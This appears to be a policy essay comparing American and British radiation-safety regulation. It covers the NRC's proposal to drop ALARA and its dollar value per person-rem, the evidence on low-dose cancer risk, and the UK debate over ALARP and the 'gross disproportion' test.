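Better shielding rarely changes V or P, so the net benefit is greatest when X + Y is smallest. Under LNT, Y is the collective dose (S) multiplied by a fixed value per unit of dose (α). The best level of protection is therefore the one that minimises:

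X + αS

A plant should keep adding protection until removing the next person-rem would cost more than α.

Suppose a repair will expose a crew to 20 person-rem in total. One shield costs $20,000 and averts 12 person-rem. A second shield costs $50,000 and averts another 5. At $5,200 per person-rem, the NRC's present value, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Cost of protection (X) | Dose left (S) | Value of remaining harm (αS) | Total |
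|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | $0 | 20 person-rem | $104,000 | $104,000 |
| First shield | $20,000 | 8 person-rem | $41,600 | $61,600 |
| Both shields | $70,000 | 3 person-rem | $15,600 | $85,600 |

The plant should install only the first shield, although the crew would receive less radiation with both. The second shield costs $50,000 and prevents $26,000 of harm. It would avert about 0.003 expected deaths, at a cost of about $17 million per death averted.

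### The price of a person-rem

The NRC first needed a value for α in the 1970s, when it was writing rules on routine releases from reactors. Published estimates ran from $10 to $980 per person-rem. The commissioners found no consensus and adopted $1,000 as an interim measure in 1975. The NRC gives the later history in NUREG-1530, its report on the conversion factor:

| Date | Value per person-rem | Basis |
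|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $1,000 | Interim figure, slightly above the highest published estimate |
| 1995 | $2,000 | VSL of $3 million × risk of 0.00073 per person-rem, rounded to the nearest thousand |
| 2022 | $5,200, in 2014 dollars | VSL of $9.0 million × risk of 0.00058 per person-rem |

The $9.0 million is the average of the values that the Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency used. Analysts also test $2,600 and $7,800 per person-rem to show how uncertain the result is. The second shield is not justified at any of these values, because its benefits would match its cost only if a person-rem were worth at least $10,000.

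NRC staff are supposed to update the figure using this formula:

current value = $5,200 × inflation since 2014 × (real income growth since 2014)^0.5

American prices have risen by roughly 40% since 2014, which alone brings the figure to a little over $7,000. The rule on reactor effluents (the radioactive liquids and gases that plants release in normal operation) has kept the interim $1,000 for half a century, and only a formal rulemaking can change it.

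A power company may still have good reason to buy the second shield. A specialist welder who reaches her yearly dose limit can't do more radiation work that year, and the company has to find a replacement. If the shield saved $30,000 in replacement labour as well as preventing $26,000 of harm to health, it would be worth its price. NUREG-1530 describes such costs as valid considerations and predicts that companies will keep using values above $5,200 because of them.

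### The evidence below 100 mSv

The value of α also depends on whether small doses cause cancer at all. Researchers can't settle this just by counting cancers, because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. At ICRP's figure of 5% per sievert, an extra 100 mSv would raise that rate to only 20.5%. To have an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference between an exposed and an unexposed group, researchers would need about 50,000 people in each and would have to follow them all until death. For a dose of 10 mSv, they would need about 5 million in each.

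The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki provide the longest record. Among about 80,000 survivors, researchers had counted some 22,500 solid cancers by 2009, of which roughly 1,000 were due to radiation. For a person exposed at 30, each gray raised the cancer rate at age 70 by about 47%, so 100 mGy (100 mSv for this kind of radiation) would raise it by about 5%. The increase was still just statistically significant among survivors who had received less than 100 mGy. In an earlier analysis of deaths, the best estimate of a threshold was zero, but the data could not exclude one as high as about 150 mGy.

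INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, covers people who received their doses over decades instead of all at once. Its 2023 analysis included 309,932 workers, most of whom had received far less than 100 mGy over their careers. Deaths from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray (90% interval 27% to 77%). The increase per gray was about twice as large, though less certain, at doses below 100 mGy. These results count against ICRP's halving of the risk for slow exposure. At 52% per gray, 20 mSv would cause about two deaths in the imaginary town of 1,000 people instead of one.

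INWORKS lacked smoking records for most workers, but leaving out lung cancer made little difference to the result, so smoking probably doesn't explain it. Even a study this large can't show whether the linear trend continues below about 20 mSv, because the uncertainty at those doses is greater than the predicted effect.

The Million Person Study, which covers American radiation workers and veterans, has produced more mixed results. Among about 135,000 nuclear power plant workers, deaths from leukaemia rose by 15% per 100 mGy, with a 90% interval from almost zero to 31%. Deaths from lung cancer fell by 5% over the same dose, with a 95% interval from a 10% fall to no change. Smoking is a more likely explanation for this fall than a protective effect of radiation, if the workers with the highest doses smoked less. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework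 Under Executive Order 14300* suggests completing the study within three to five years as an affordable way to learn more.

Some of the strongest recent evidence comes from a study of 3.7 million children in the United States and Ontario, which Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025. Of these children, 2,961 developed blood cancers. Children whose bone marrow had received 15 to 20 mGy from medical scans developed these cancers at 1.8 times the rate of unexposed children, and those who had received 50 to 100 mGy did so at 3.6 times the rate. Some of the illnesses that led doctors to scan children may also lead to cancer, so radiation may not account for the whole increase. The study also can't show how radiation affects adults or whether the same pattern holds for solid cancers.

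#### For and against a threshold

People who favour a threshold point out that cells constantly repair damaged DNA and have more time to do so when the dose arrives slowly. On the coast of Kerala in India, where the sand is naturally radioactive, a study of about 70,000 residents found no excess of cancer. The cancer rate fell by an estimated 13% per gray, with a 95% interval from a 58% fall to a 46% rise. The top of that range is almost the same as the bomb survivors' figure, so the study is weaker evidence for a threshold than its main result suggests.

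Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* (2025) proposes keeping the workers' limit of 5 rem (50 mSv) a year but abolishing ALARA and every other limit beneath it, and considering a 10 rem limit later. It also proposes raising the public limit from 1 mSv to 5 mSv a year, partly because the average American already receives 6.2 mSv. However, about half of that average comes from medical procedures, which benefit the patients who receive the dose.

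Doubts about the harm from doses below 100 mSv do little to justify limits this high, because yearly doses add up. A worker who received the existing limit of 50 mSv a year would reach 100 mSv in two years. Seventy years at 5 mSv a year comes to 350 mSv, which at ICRP's risk coefficient means about a 1 in 57 chance of a fatal cancer.

Defenders of LNT point out that a threshold would require DNA repair to be completely effective at low doses. A single particle track can damage DNA, and the body's later defences against tumours sometimes fail. The NRC repeats this argument in its July 2026 proposal. It also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem (10 mSv). The risk at low doses could also be higher than LNT predicts, since several of the studies found more cancer there than ICRP's coefficient implies.

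On this evidence, a threshold near 100 mSv looks unlikely, but one of a few millisieverts is still possible. A regulator who saw a 50% chance of such a low threshold could halve α for the smallest doses, to $2,600, but would have no reason to set it at zero.

### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The order's goal is to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. Section 5(b) required the agency to reconsider LNT and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed doses above which exposure is not allowed.

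Only four years earlier, the NRC had rejected three petitions to abandon LNT. The petitions argued, among other things, that low doses are good for people, but the NRC found no compelling evidence of this. It also defended ALARA, explaining that licensees need only take reasonable measures and don't have to reach the lowest possible dose.

The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, according to McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026). In March 2026, people who had seen the NRC's draft rule told reporters that it would discontinue LNT as well as ALARA (E&E News, *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard*, 2026).

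The proposal the NRC released on 1 July stopped short of that. The agency said that no replacement for the linear model was ready for regulatory use, and that the science didn't support a fixed safe dose for cancer. The proposal would keep a linear model and the current dose limits but delete the term ALARA from the agency's rules and guidance. The agency cites global competition in energy-intensive technologies such as artificial intelligence as one reason for urgency.

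### What would replace ALARA

The NRC calls the replacement a "graded approach to dose management". Licensees would have to take specified actions once expected doses passed set levels:

- **Above 1 mSv (100 millirem) a year for a worker:** train the worker in radiation safety.
- **Above 5 mSv (500 millirem) a year for a worker:** monitor that worker's own dose.
- **Above 50 mSv (5 rem) a year for a worker:** use a formal procedure for exceeding the annual limit.
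- **From 0.25 mSv (25 millirem) a year for a member of the public:** compare the cost of reducing the dose with the benefit.

The worker triggers at 1 and 5 mSv are already in the regulations. The public trigger would come from guidance, which would describe one acceptable way to comply and leave licensees free to propose others. A licensee would not have to analyse public doses below 0.25 mSv.

The headline limits stay the same, but the proposal would make several of them easier to exceed:

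| Exposure | Present rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 50 mSv a year; a rarely practical procedure allows up to 100 mSv | 50 mSv a year; a simpler procedure allows up to 100 mSv |
| Public | 1 mSv a year; up to 5 mSv with permission | 1 mSv a year; more with permission, and no fixed ceiling |
| Public, hourly | 0.02 mSv in any hour from outside sources | No hourly limit |
| Air emissions | 0.1 mSv a year as a constraint | 0.25 mSv a year, also applied to reactor effluents |
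| Carers of patients in hospital | 5 mSv, or more by exemption | 20 mSv, or more by exemption |
| Carers of patients sent home | 5 mSv per release | 50 mSv per course of treatment |

The new procedure would let workers use allowance left over from earlier years. Someone who had received 10 mSv in each of the past four years could receive 100 mSv in the fifth, because the five-year total of 140 mSv would still be below 250. Women who had declared a pregnancy and workers under 18 couldn't take part. The existing procedure also permits 100 mSv in a year, but it requires the worker's lifetime dose history, and no licensee has reported using it since it began in 1991. ICRP's recommended limit allows only 100 mSv over five years.

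The effluent change would raise the extra risk of fatal cancer from about 3.5 to 8.75 in 10,000 for someone who received the full permitted dose every year for 70 years. Hardly anyone would receive that much. When the Environmental Protection Agency studied 412 facilities, most exposed their neighbours to no more than 0.01 mSv a year, and none exceeded the present limit of 0.1 mSv. The proposed increase is therefore fairly safe at existing sites, but these low doses also weaken the NRC's claim that the present constraint is overly burdensome.

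The more generous rules for carers are better justified. A parent who sits with a child during radiation treatment gives comfort that may be part of the treatment, and faces the risk only for a short time. The parent also accepts that risk knowingly, whereas people living near a plant have not chosen theirs. Many parents would gladly accept the one-in-a-thousand risk that comes with 20 mSv.

States that license radioactive materials under agreements with the NRC would also have to delete the ALARA duty. Existing licensees could keep their present programmes.

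The NRC took comments until 31 August. Four days earlier, Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, described the change as still in preparation. The NRC said in July that it expected to finish within months, but it had not issued a final rule by early September 2026.

### How much money is at stake

The NRC's main complaint is that "reasonable" doesn't clearly define when licensees can stop reducing doses. Its regulation requires them to make "every reasonable effort" and lists technology, economics and social benefits as considerations, but gives no method for weighing them. An inspector can always ask why a plant didn't reduce doses a little further. The agency says that licensees have come to treat any available dose reduction as mandatory, and that the values they put on avoiding a person-rem vary widely and greatly exceed the NRC's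 own.

The large gap between licensees' values and the NRC's is poor evidence of waste. NUREG-1530, which the proposal uses as its benchmark, attributes the higher values mainly to labour costs. A company that wants to keep its welders available would still pay for shields if the NRC deleted ALARA.

The estimated savings are also small, at $9.53 million a year for industry, $704,000 for the NRC and $244,000 for the states. If all the industry's share went to power reactors, it would come to about one cent per megawatt-hour. In Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, calls the savings "quite small" and thinks they could disappear if workers demanded more pay for higher doses.

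The NRC expects its changes to record-keeping and reporting to save about 37,000 hours of work a year, nearly nine-tenths of it in industrial radiography, where technicians use radiation to inspect welds and pipes. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would be worth $3.7 million, or almost two-fifths of the industry's savings. The NRC could cut much of this paperwork without changing ALARA.

If ALARA has become very expensive, as claimed, savings this small mean that either most spending above the benchmark serves other purposes or most licensees will keep their programmes whatever the NRC does. In both cases, deleting the duty would achieve little at existing plants. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that he didn't expect major changes at those plants.

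#### The argument from new reactors

Supporters of the change give more weight to future reactors. The Breakthrough Institute's *Estimation of Cost Reductions From Risk Informed Radiation Standards* argues that radiation standards affect a plant's design as well as its running costs. Nieh expects designers of small reactors to move faster once they know exactly what the rules require. The NRC says its current use of ALARA may harm society more than the avoided doses would have, because it hinders nuclear power.

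If ALARA delays reactors, it could easily cause more deaths than it prevents. A one-gigawatt reactor produces about 8 TWh a year. At Markandya and Wilkinson's European death rates, air pollution from generating that much electricity would cause about 22 deaths if the fuel were gas and nearly 200 if it were coal. American plants may be cleaner, and a new reactor may displace wind or solar power instead. Even so, bringing one reactor into service a year earlier could save more lives than ALARA saves in several years at existing plants.

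The NRC hasn't identified how many reactors ALARA has delayed, or by how long, and the savings it has quantified are too small to determine whether a company builds a reactor. High construction costs and slow licensing are more obvious obstacles. The agency says it couldn't quantify some savings and benefits, but it should have tried to estimate the benefit of avoiding delays, at least roughly, because the case for abolishing ALARA depends on it.

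### Whether doses would rise

The Committee to Bridge the Gap (2026), an American nuclear watchdog group, told the NRC that the executive order required the agency to consider "dramatically weakening" its radiation standard. In *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network objects that the draft cost-benefit analysis counts increased exposure for workers and the public as a benefit without calculating the increase. The group wants the NRC to count that exposure as a cost.

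That is a serious omission, because the extra exposure could cancel the total savings of about $10.5 million a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, the harm would exceed the savings if collective dose rose by more than about 2,000 person-rem a year. For 100,000 workers, that is an extra 0.2 mSv each per year, only 0.4% of the annual limit. It would be expected to cause slightly more than one death a year. The $5,200 is in 2014 dollars, so adjusting it for inflation would lower the break-even point.

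The NRC replies that it isn't lowering its standard of safety. In announcing the proposal, the NRC (2026) said the dose limits are "well below levels associated with known health effects". It also expects the remaining standards and industry practice to keep protecting people.

The claim about the limits is hard to defend for workers. A person who received 50 mSv every year for 40 years would accumulate 2 Sv, a dose at which the bomb survivors clearly had more cancer. At ICRP's coefficient for adult workers, the lifetime risk would be about 8%. The proposal itself includes a warning against treating the annual limits as a boundary between safe and unsafe doses.

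Industry practice is a better defence. Few workers receive doses near the limit, and companies would still have labour costs that encourage them to keep doses down. But the NRC attributes today's low doses largely to programmes founded on ALARA, so it can't assume doses would stay low without the rule. The risk is greater at new plants. If a designer leaves out shielding that would have been cheap to install during construction, workers may receive the extra dose for decades, because adding shielding later costs much more.

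Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of ICRP, supports a graded approach but wants tighter safeguards. In the Nuclear News article, she argues that employers should start monitoring individual workers at 1 mSv a year instead of 5, and that the NRC shouldn't let workers exceed the annual limit without considering their lifetime dose. She also worries that employers might reward workers for accepting more radiation, which would make their consent less voluntary. Bahadori, who broadly supports the proposal, thinks low effluent limits help the industry too, because they make it easy to rebut claims that nuclear plants harm their neighbours.

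### Keeping the duty and adding a number

The NRC could fix the vagueness it complains about without abolishing the duty. It proposes to let licensees refuse any measure that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided. This is essentially ICRP's 1977 formula, and under it a plant would not have had to buy the second shield. Inspectors would have a clear limit to check against, and a licensee could still spend more for its own reasons.

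The formula can also justify adding protection. A $1,000 shield that averted 5 person-rem would prevent $26,000 of harm, so any plant following the formula should install it, as ALARA also requires. The NRC's proposed definition is weaker because it says the purpose of the graded approach is to ensure that nobody exceeds the limit. A plant whose crew was already well below 50 mSv could argue that it didn't need the shield. The NRC planned to issue detailed guidance later and could close this gap by requiring licensees to take any measure that costs less than the benchmark.

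The agency says it wants to restore the original meaning of ALARA through "optimisation", the term ICRP now prefers. But the International Atomic Energy Agency defines optimisation as finding the level of protection that keeps exposure as low as reasonably achievable. A rule that excused licensees from measures whose benefits were 26 times their cost would not meet that definition.

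## Britain's test of gross disproportion

Under the NRC's proposal, American licensees could refuse any measure that failed a cost-benefit test. British operators have less freedom to refuse, because they must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Courts and regulators have generally taken this to mean that they must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The duty applies to farms and building sites as well as nuclear power stations. In November 2025 a government taskforce recommended dropping the word "grossly".

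### From a mine roadway to a general duty

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner died when an unsupported stretch of underground road gave way. Mine owners had to make such roads secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable", and the Coal Board argued that shoring up every road in every mine would cost too much. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, before any accident happens. The owner can leave out the precaution only by showing that this burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The court ruled for the miner's widow because the Coal Board hadn't shown this for the road that collapsed.

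Parliament made the duty general in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Employers must protect their workers, and anyone else the work endangers, "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a criminal trial, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The Act doesn't define the phrase, so its meaning still depends on the courts.

### Three bands of risk

A judge can apply the test after an accident, but a reactor designer needs to know beforehand how safe a plant must be. In his 1987 report on the planned Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to publish guidelines. It did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised in 1992), and extended the approach to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE sorts risks into three bands according to a person's yearly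 chance of death:

| Band | Workers | Public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | The duty still applies, but regulators don't usually press for more |

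The upper line is stricter for the public because neighbours have the risk imposed on them. These lines are policy rather than law, but they fit the legal dose limits fairly well. At 5% per sievert, the public limit of 1 mSv a year carries a 1 in 20,000 risk, which is in the middle band.

HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It regards an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance of it happening is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The chemical plant used to illustrate the J-value had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 100 people, which would be well over that limit, although each neighbour's risk was only 1 in 100,000.

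Neither Parliament nor HSE has said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. At the Sizewell B inquiry, officials suggested that costs could reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, and two to ten times for risks to the public, depending on the level of risk. According to the government taskforce's report, Fingleton's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the nuclear industry now uses a factor of 10 at the top of the middle band and 1 at the bottom. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the safety regulator, calls its numerical versions of these two boundaries the Basic Safety Level and the Basic Safety Objective.

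### Paying more than a measure is worth

Suppose 20 people live beside a chemical store, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying in a fire there. The owner could remove the risk with a £300,000 sprinkler system that would last 40 years.

1. **Deaths averted.** 20 people × 1/20,000 × 40 years = 0.04 expected deaths.
2. **Benefit.** At £2 million per death averted, close to the figure the British Treasury uses, this is worth £80,000.
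3. **Ordinary cost-benefit test.** The system costs 3.75 times its benefit, so the owner should not buy it.
4. **Gross disproportion.** A risk of 1 in 20,000 is near the top of the public's middle band. Sliding the factor from 10 at the top to 1 at the bottom gives about 5.5 on a linear scale and 7 on a logarithmic one. The owner must therefore be willing to spend at least £440,000, and has to buy the system.

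If the sprinklers cost £1 million, or 12.5 times the benefit, the owner could refuse.

The £300,000 is equivalent to £7.5 million per death averted. The same money could prevent nearly four times as many deaths if spent on measures that only just passed an ordinary cost-benefit test, such as safer road junctions. But a regulator can't order a chemical company to rebuild junctions, so in practice the company would often keep the money instead. The objection is stronger when a public body is paying.

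### Why tilt the scale

One reason for the tilt is that risk estimates are uncertain, and an operator who relies on a wrong one may kill people. Ord and colleagues' correction for model error supports some extra caution, especially when the calculated probability is very small. But engineers often allow for uncertainty by using pessimistic values in the estimate, and multiplying the result by 10 then counts the same doubt twice. The sliding scale also fits this reason badly, because it gives the least protection against error where the calculated risk is lowest, which is where a mistake in the model matters most.

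A better reason is that the people at risk usually don't pay for the precaution. If the owner of the chemical store leaves out the sprinklers, it saves money while its neighbours bear the risk. People also typically demand more to accept an imposed risk than they would pay to remove it. This justifies a factor that rises with individual risk, since such a factor protects those who bear an unusually large share. The argument is less persuasive when electricity customers or taxpayers end up paying for the precaution, as they do for much of Britain's nuclear industry, though even then the people living nearest bear most of the risk.

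The third reason is that the public particularly dislikes some hazards, including radiation.

### Should dread of radiation count?

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described surveys in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by how risky they were. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed expected deaths, but the public also cared whether a hazard was involuntary, hard to control, unfairly distributed or able to kill many people at once. None of these concerns is irrational, and a company that wants to impose a risk on a town can't dismiss them by pointing out that more people die in cars.

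Slovic also pointed out that an accident can cause enormous losses without killing many people if the public takes it as a sign that the technology is out of control. His example was Three Mile Island. The reactor closures in Japan and Germany after Fukushima are a larger one. Even someone who thinks the fear was exaggerated should count the cost of the public reaction when deciding how much to spend on preventing the next accident.

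In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued for caution about such fears because when an outcome provokes strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. In one experiment he cites, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18.

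If dread of radiation behaves like dread of the shock, cutting a tiny risk by nine-tenths will barely reduce the dread. The regulator would be making customers pay for a precaution that reassures hardly anyone, especially if it is a filter that few neighbours have heard of. Sunstein accepts that fear is a real harm, even when it is groundless, and that governments may spend money to relieve it, but he would first try giving people information.

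The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Dread is a good reason to spend more on preventing an accident that would empty a city or close a country's reactors, but not on trimming routine doses. Regulators also shouldn't count it twice. In 2001 HSE doubled its usual value for preventing a death if the death was from cancer, because it judged that people would pay a premium to avoid dying that way. Combined with a disproportion factor of 10, that would raise the price of preventing a cancer death from £2 million to £40 million.

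### How caution became a ratchet

John Fingleton, an economist who used to run the Office of Fair Trading, led the taskforce. It published its report on 24 November 2025, and the government immediately accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *GOING NUCLEAR* (2026). Fingleton calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. He blames disproportionate safety decisions, overlapping regulators, badly drafted laws, indecisive ministers and companies that face little competition.

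In his account of ALARP, people in the industry have concentrated on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable". ONR publishes examples of good practice to guide its inspectors, but designers treat them as compulsory because that seems the easiest route to approval. The newest plant then becomes the example for the next one, so standards rise even if the risk has not increased. Companies seldom object, since arguing with the regulator may take longer than installing another safety system. One company told the taskforce that it had avoided modular manufacturing because it thought the regulator would dislike it, though the regulator said that nobody had asked.

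Most ALARP assessments are also purely qualitative. Companies often calculate how much a measure would reduce the risk but rarely compare this with the cost, so neither they nor the inspectors can tell whether the cost is disproportionate, let alone grossly so. Fingleton recommends much wider use of cost-benefit analysis, which would be worth doing whichever test applies.

His main numerical example is ONR's objective for the dose that people outside a site receive from a plant's normal operation. HSE's broadly acceptable risk is one in a million a year. Dividing that by a risk of 5% per sievert gives 0.02 mSv a year, about a quarter of the dose from a transatlantic flight and under a hundredth of the 2.7 mSv the average person in Britain receives each year. Below this level, inspectors don't spend more time on the safety case, but operators must still make any further reduction that is reasonably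 practicable. In 2006 the regulator lowered some of its dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

The 0.02 mSv objective comes from the same one-in-a-million threshold that HSE uses for other industries, which weakens the comparison with background radiation. Some other countries plan for public doses of 0.1 to 0.3 mSv a year. At 5% per sievert, those doses carry risks of 5 to 15 in a million, so adopting them as the objective would treat a higher risk as broadly acceptable near a reactor than near a chemical works. Lowering objectives merely because companies have met them is harder to defend, since it penalises good performance.

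### The examples of disproportionate spending

In its report, the taskforce illustrated its case with examples from nuclear power and other industries. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) highlights one of them, a £60 million water treatment plant at Hinkley Point C, the power station under construction in Somerset.

| Project | Cost or saving | What the money bought | Rules involved |
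|---|---|---|---|
| Hinkley Point C, fish protection | £700 million | Up to about 550 protected fish a year | Habitats |
| Hinkley Point C, water treatment | £60 million | Removal of natural metals from groundwater | Environmental |
| HS2 railway, bat tunnel | £100 million | Protection for about 300 bats | Habitats |
| Dogger Bank South wind farms | £173 million | Compensation for 719 pairs of guillemots | Habitats |
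| Hitachi-GE reactor, extra air filters | "Expensive", no figure | A cut equal to one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit | ALARP |
| Atomic Weapons Establishment | £94 million and nine months saved | Proportionate earthquake protection | ALARP |

Over 60 years, the fish protection at Hinkley Point C would cost about £21,000 for each fish saved. More recent estimates suggest it may save only about 120 fish a year, which would raise the cost to about £94,000 each. These figures cover only five kinds of fish, and the equipment presumably saves others too, but the money would probably do more for wildlife elsewhere. Removing a weir from the River Monnow, for example, cost £100,000 and reopened 160 km of habitat, where young salmon later appeared.

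The examples are a much weaker argument against gross disproportion. All the expensive ones arose under environmental law, so changing the ALARP test wouldn't have prevented them. The Atomic Weapons Establishment made its saving under the existing test by arguing its case.

The air filters were almost certainly a waste of money, but the gross disproportion test didn't require them. If they cut the dose to each of 1,000 neighbours by 0.0001 mSv a year, 60 years of filtering would avert 0.0003 expected deaths. Even with the doubled value for preventing a cancer death and a disproportion factor of 10, that justifies spending only £12,000. In another case, some inspectors wanted Hitachi-GE to adopt Sizewell B's 30 cm limit on how high cranes could lift spent fuel, although the two designs were very different. One way to comply involved a 230-metre ramp structure. ONR eventually accepted the original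 design, after the company had spent considerable time and money on the dispute.

### Replacing gross disproportion with proportionality

Fingleton proposes regulations under the 1974 Act that would require only proportionate measures. Decision-makers would consider the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, how many people it could harm and how badly, the cost and difficulty of the measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. Under a separate direction, regulators would treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as already ALARP, unless there were strong reasons to think otherwise.

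Fingleton argues that the present law is inconsistent, relying partly on *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011). Knitting-factory workers in that case had suffered hearing loss from noise at levels that official guidance then allowed. The Supreme Court ruled for their employers by three to two. Lord Mance, in the majority, described "gross disproportion" as "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Fingleton acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether this remark is binding. There is a good argument that it isn't, because the main issue was whether the factories were unsafe by the standards of their time.

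The consideration about desirable activities would let decision-makers look at the harm that delay causes. As with ALARA in America, that harm could easily exceed the benefit of a slightly lower dose. If gas plants replaced a year's output from one Hinkley Point C reactor (about 12 TWh), they would emit about 4.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and their pollution would kill about 34 people at the death rate Markandya and Wilkinson give for gas. ALARP doesn't explicitly account for such wider effects.

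Precautions can also shift risk from one part of the industry to another. Each operator has to reduce only the risks it controls, so extra safety work at a naval dockyard could delay repairs that submarine crews depend on. Fingleton wants the Ministry of Defence and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority to weigh such risks together.

The proposed test's weakness is that it would change most where the present one is easiest to defend. The disproportion factor is already 1 at the bottom of the middle band, so proportionality would make little difference to trivial doses. At the top, people living beside the chemical store could lose their sprinklers. A regulator could deal with most of Fingleton's complaints by enforcing the low factor for low risks and requiring companies to show their calculations, while keeping the higher factor for people in serious danger.

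### The government's response

The government set out its plans in *Building our nuclear nation* on 13 March 2026. It supported all 47 recommendations and promised to implement them by the end of 2027, subject to Parliament's timetable. However, its promise on gross disproportion was narrower than Fingleton had asked for. It said it would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, but did not say it would replace the test. Its summary of the case law states the test backwards, as whether the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost, and this error supports the case for a clear definition.

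If the definition sets a maximum factor of 3, the owner of the chemical store could refuse the sprinklers, but not if it sets a maximum of 5. The government planned to consult by summer 2026 and settle any changes by the end of the year. It also promised an expert panel on how the nuclear industry should interpret HSE's three bands, but left the bands, the legal dose limits and LNT unchanged.

The King's Speech in May 2026 announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill. In June the energy minister, Michael Shanks, told Parliament that his department was working on it (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Power*, 2026), but in late July lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers still had very little information about its contents. By the end of September, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations (Wangmo, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear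 regulatory overhaul*, 2026). Some of the promised clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late.

The regulators can change their guidance without waiting for Parliament. ONR consulted on new safety assessment principles from 27 July to 18 September and expected to publish them in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). ONR has also published a policy explaining that good practice is a regulatory concept, not a legal requirement. It has revised its guidance on safety cases to encourage clearer and more proportionate arguments, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

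### Objections to the reforms

Sophie Bolt, general secretary of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, says in Salisbury CND's *Sophie Bolt (CND)* (2026) that Britain has its present rules because nuclear power is inherently dangerous, citing Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is a good reason to regulate reactors strictly, but it doesn't show that every existing requirement is worth its cost.

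Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, who study science policy at the University of Sussex, object more specifically in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the taskforce called regulators overcautious without making its evidence easy to check, and that it neglected rare accidents with severe consequences. The first complaint is fair. The taskforce left out references for its case studies so that people would speak openly, which makes it hard for others to judge whether the examples are typical. On the second, the taskforce did list the scale of potential harm among the factors in its new test, but it gave no guidance on how much weight to give a rare disaster.

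The taskforce's own cases are the best evidence that the existing rules already allow proportionate decisions. The Atomic Weapons Establishment and Hitachi-GE both challenged excessive demands and won. But challenges take so long that the right to make them is less useful, and ONR accepts part of the criticism. Paul Fyfe, one of its directors, told the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Revisiting the nuclear roadmap* (2026) inquiry that a survey of ONR's culture had found people looking for perfection when something less would do. He expected the agency to cut its guidance by 30% to 40%, and said that nothing in the taskforce's report required lower safety standards.

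#### What regulation costs

There is little firm evidence on how much of Britain's high nuclear costs comes from the regulator's decisions. The two Hinkley Point C measures in the table come to £760 million, roughly 2% of the station's cost. In 2024 EDF, the company building it, said that adapting the design to British rules had required 7,000 changes, 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. EDF had an interest in blaming the rules for its overruns, and a count of changes doesn't show what they cost or how much safety they added.

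Delay may well cost more than equipment. If a company has spent £30 billion on an unfinished plant and pays 5% a year for the money, each year of delay adds £1.5 billion to the cost. That supports Fingleton's demand for faster decisions, but a regulator can decide faster without lowering the standard it applies.

#### The regulator's independence

In *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers worry more about who will make the decisions. ONR operates at arm's length from ministers so that political and economic pressure doesn't affect safety decisions. The government wants ONR to be able to consider economic growth, climate and national security, and plans a new commission to settle disputes between regulators. The lawyers fear that a single body under clearer ministerial direction would be more open to political influence, and that courts might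 have to rule on decisions that seemed to put speed before safety.

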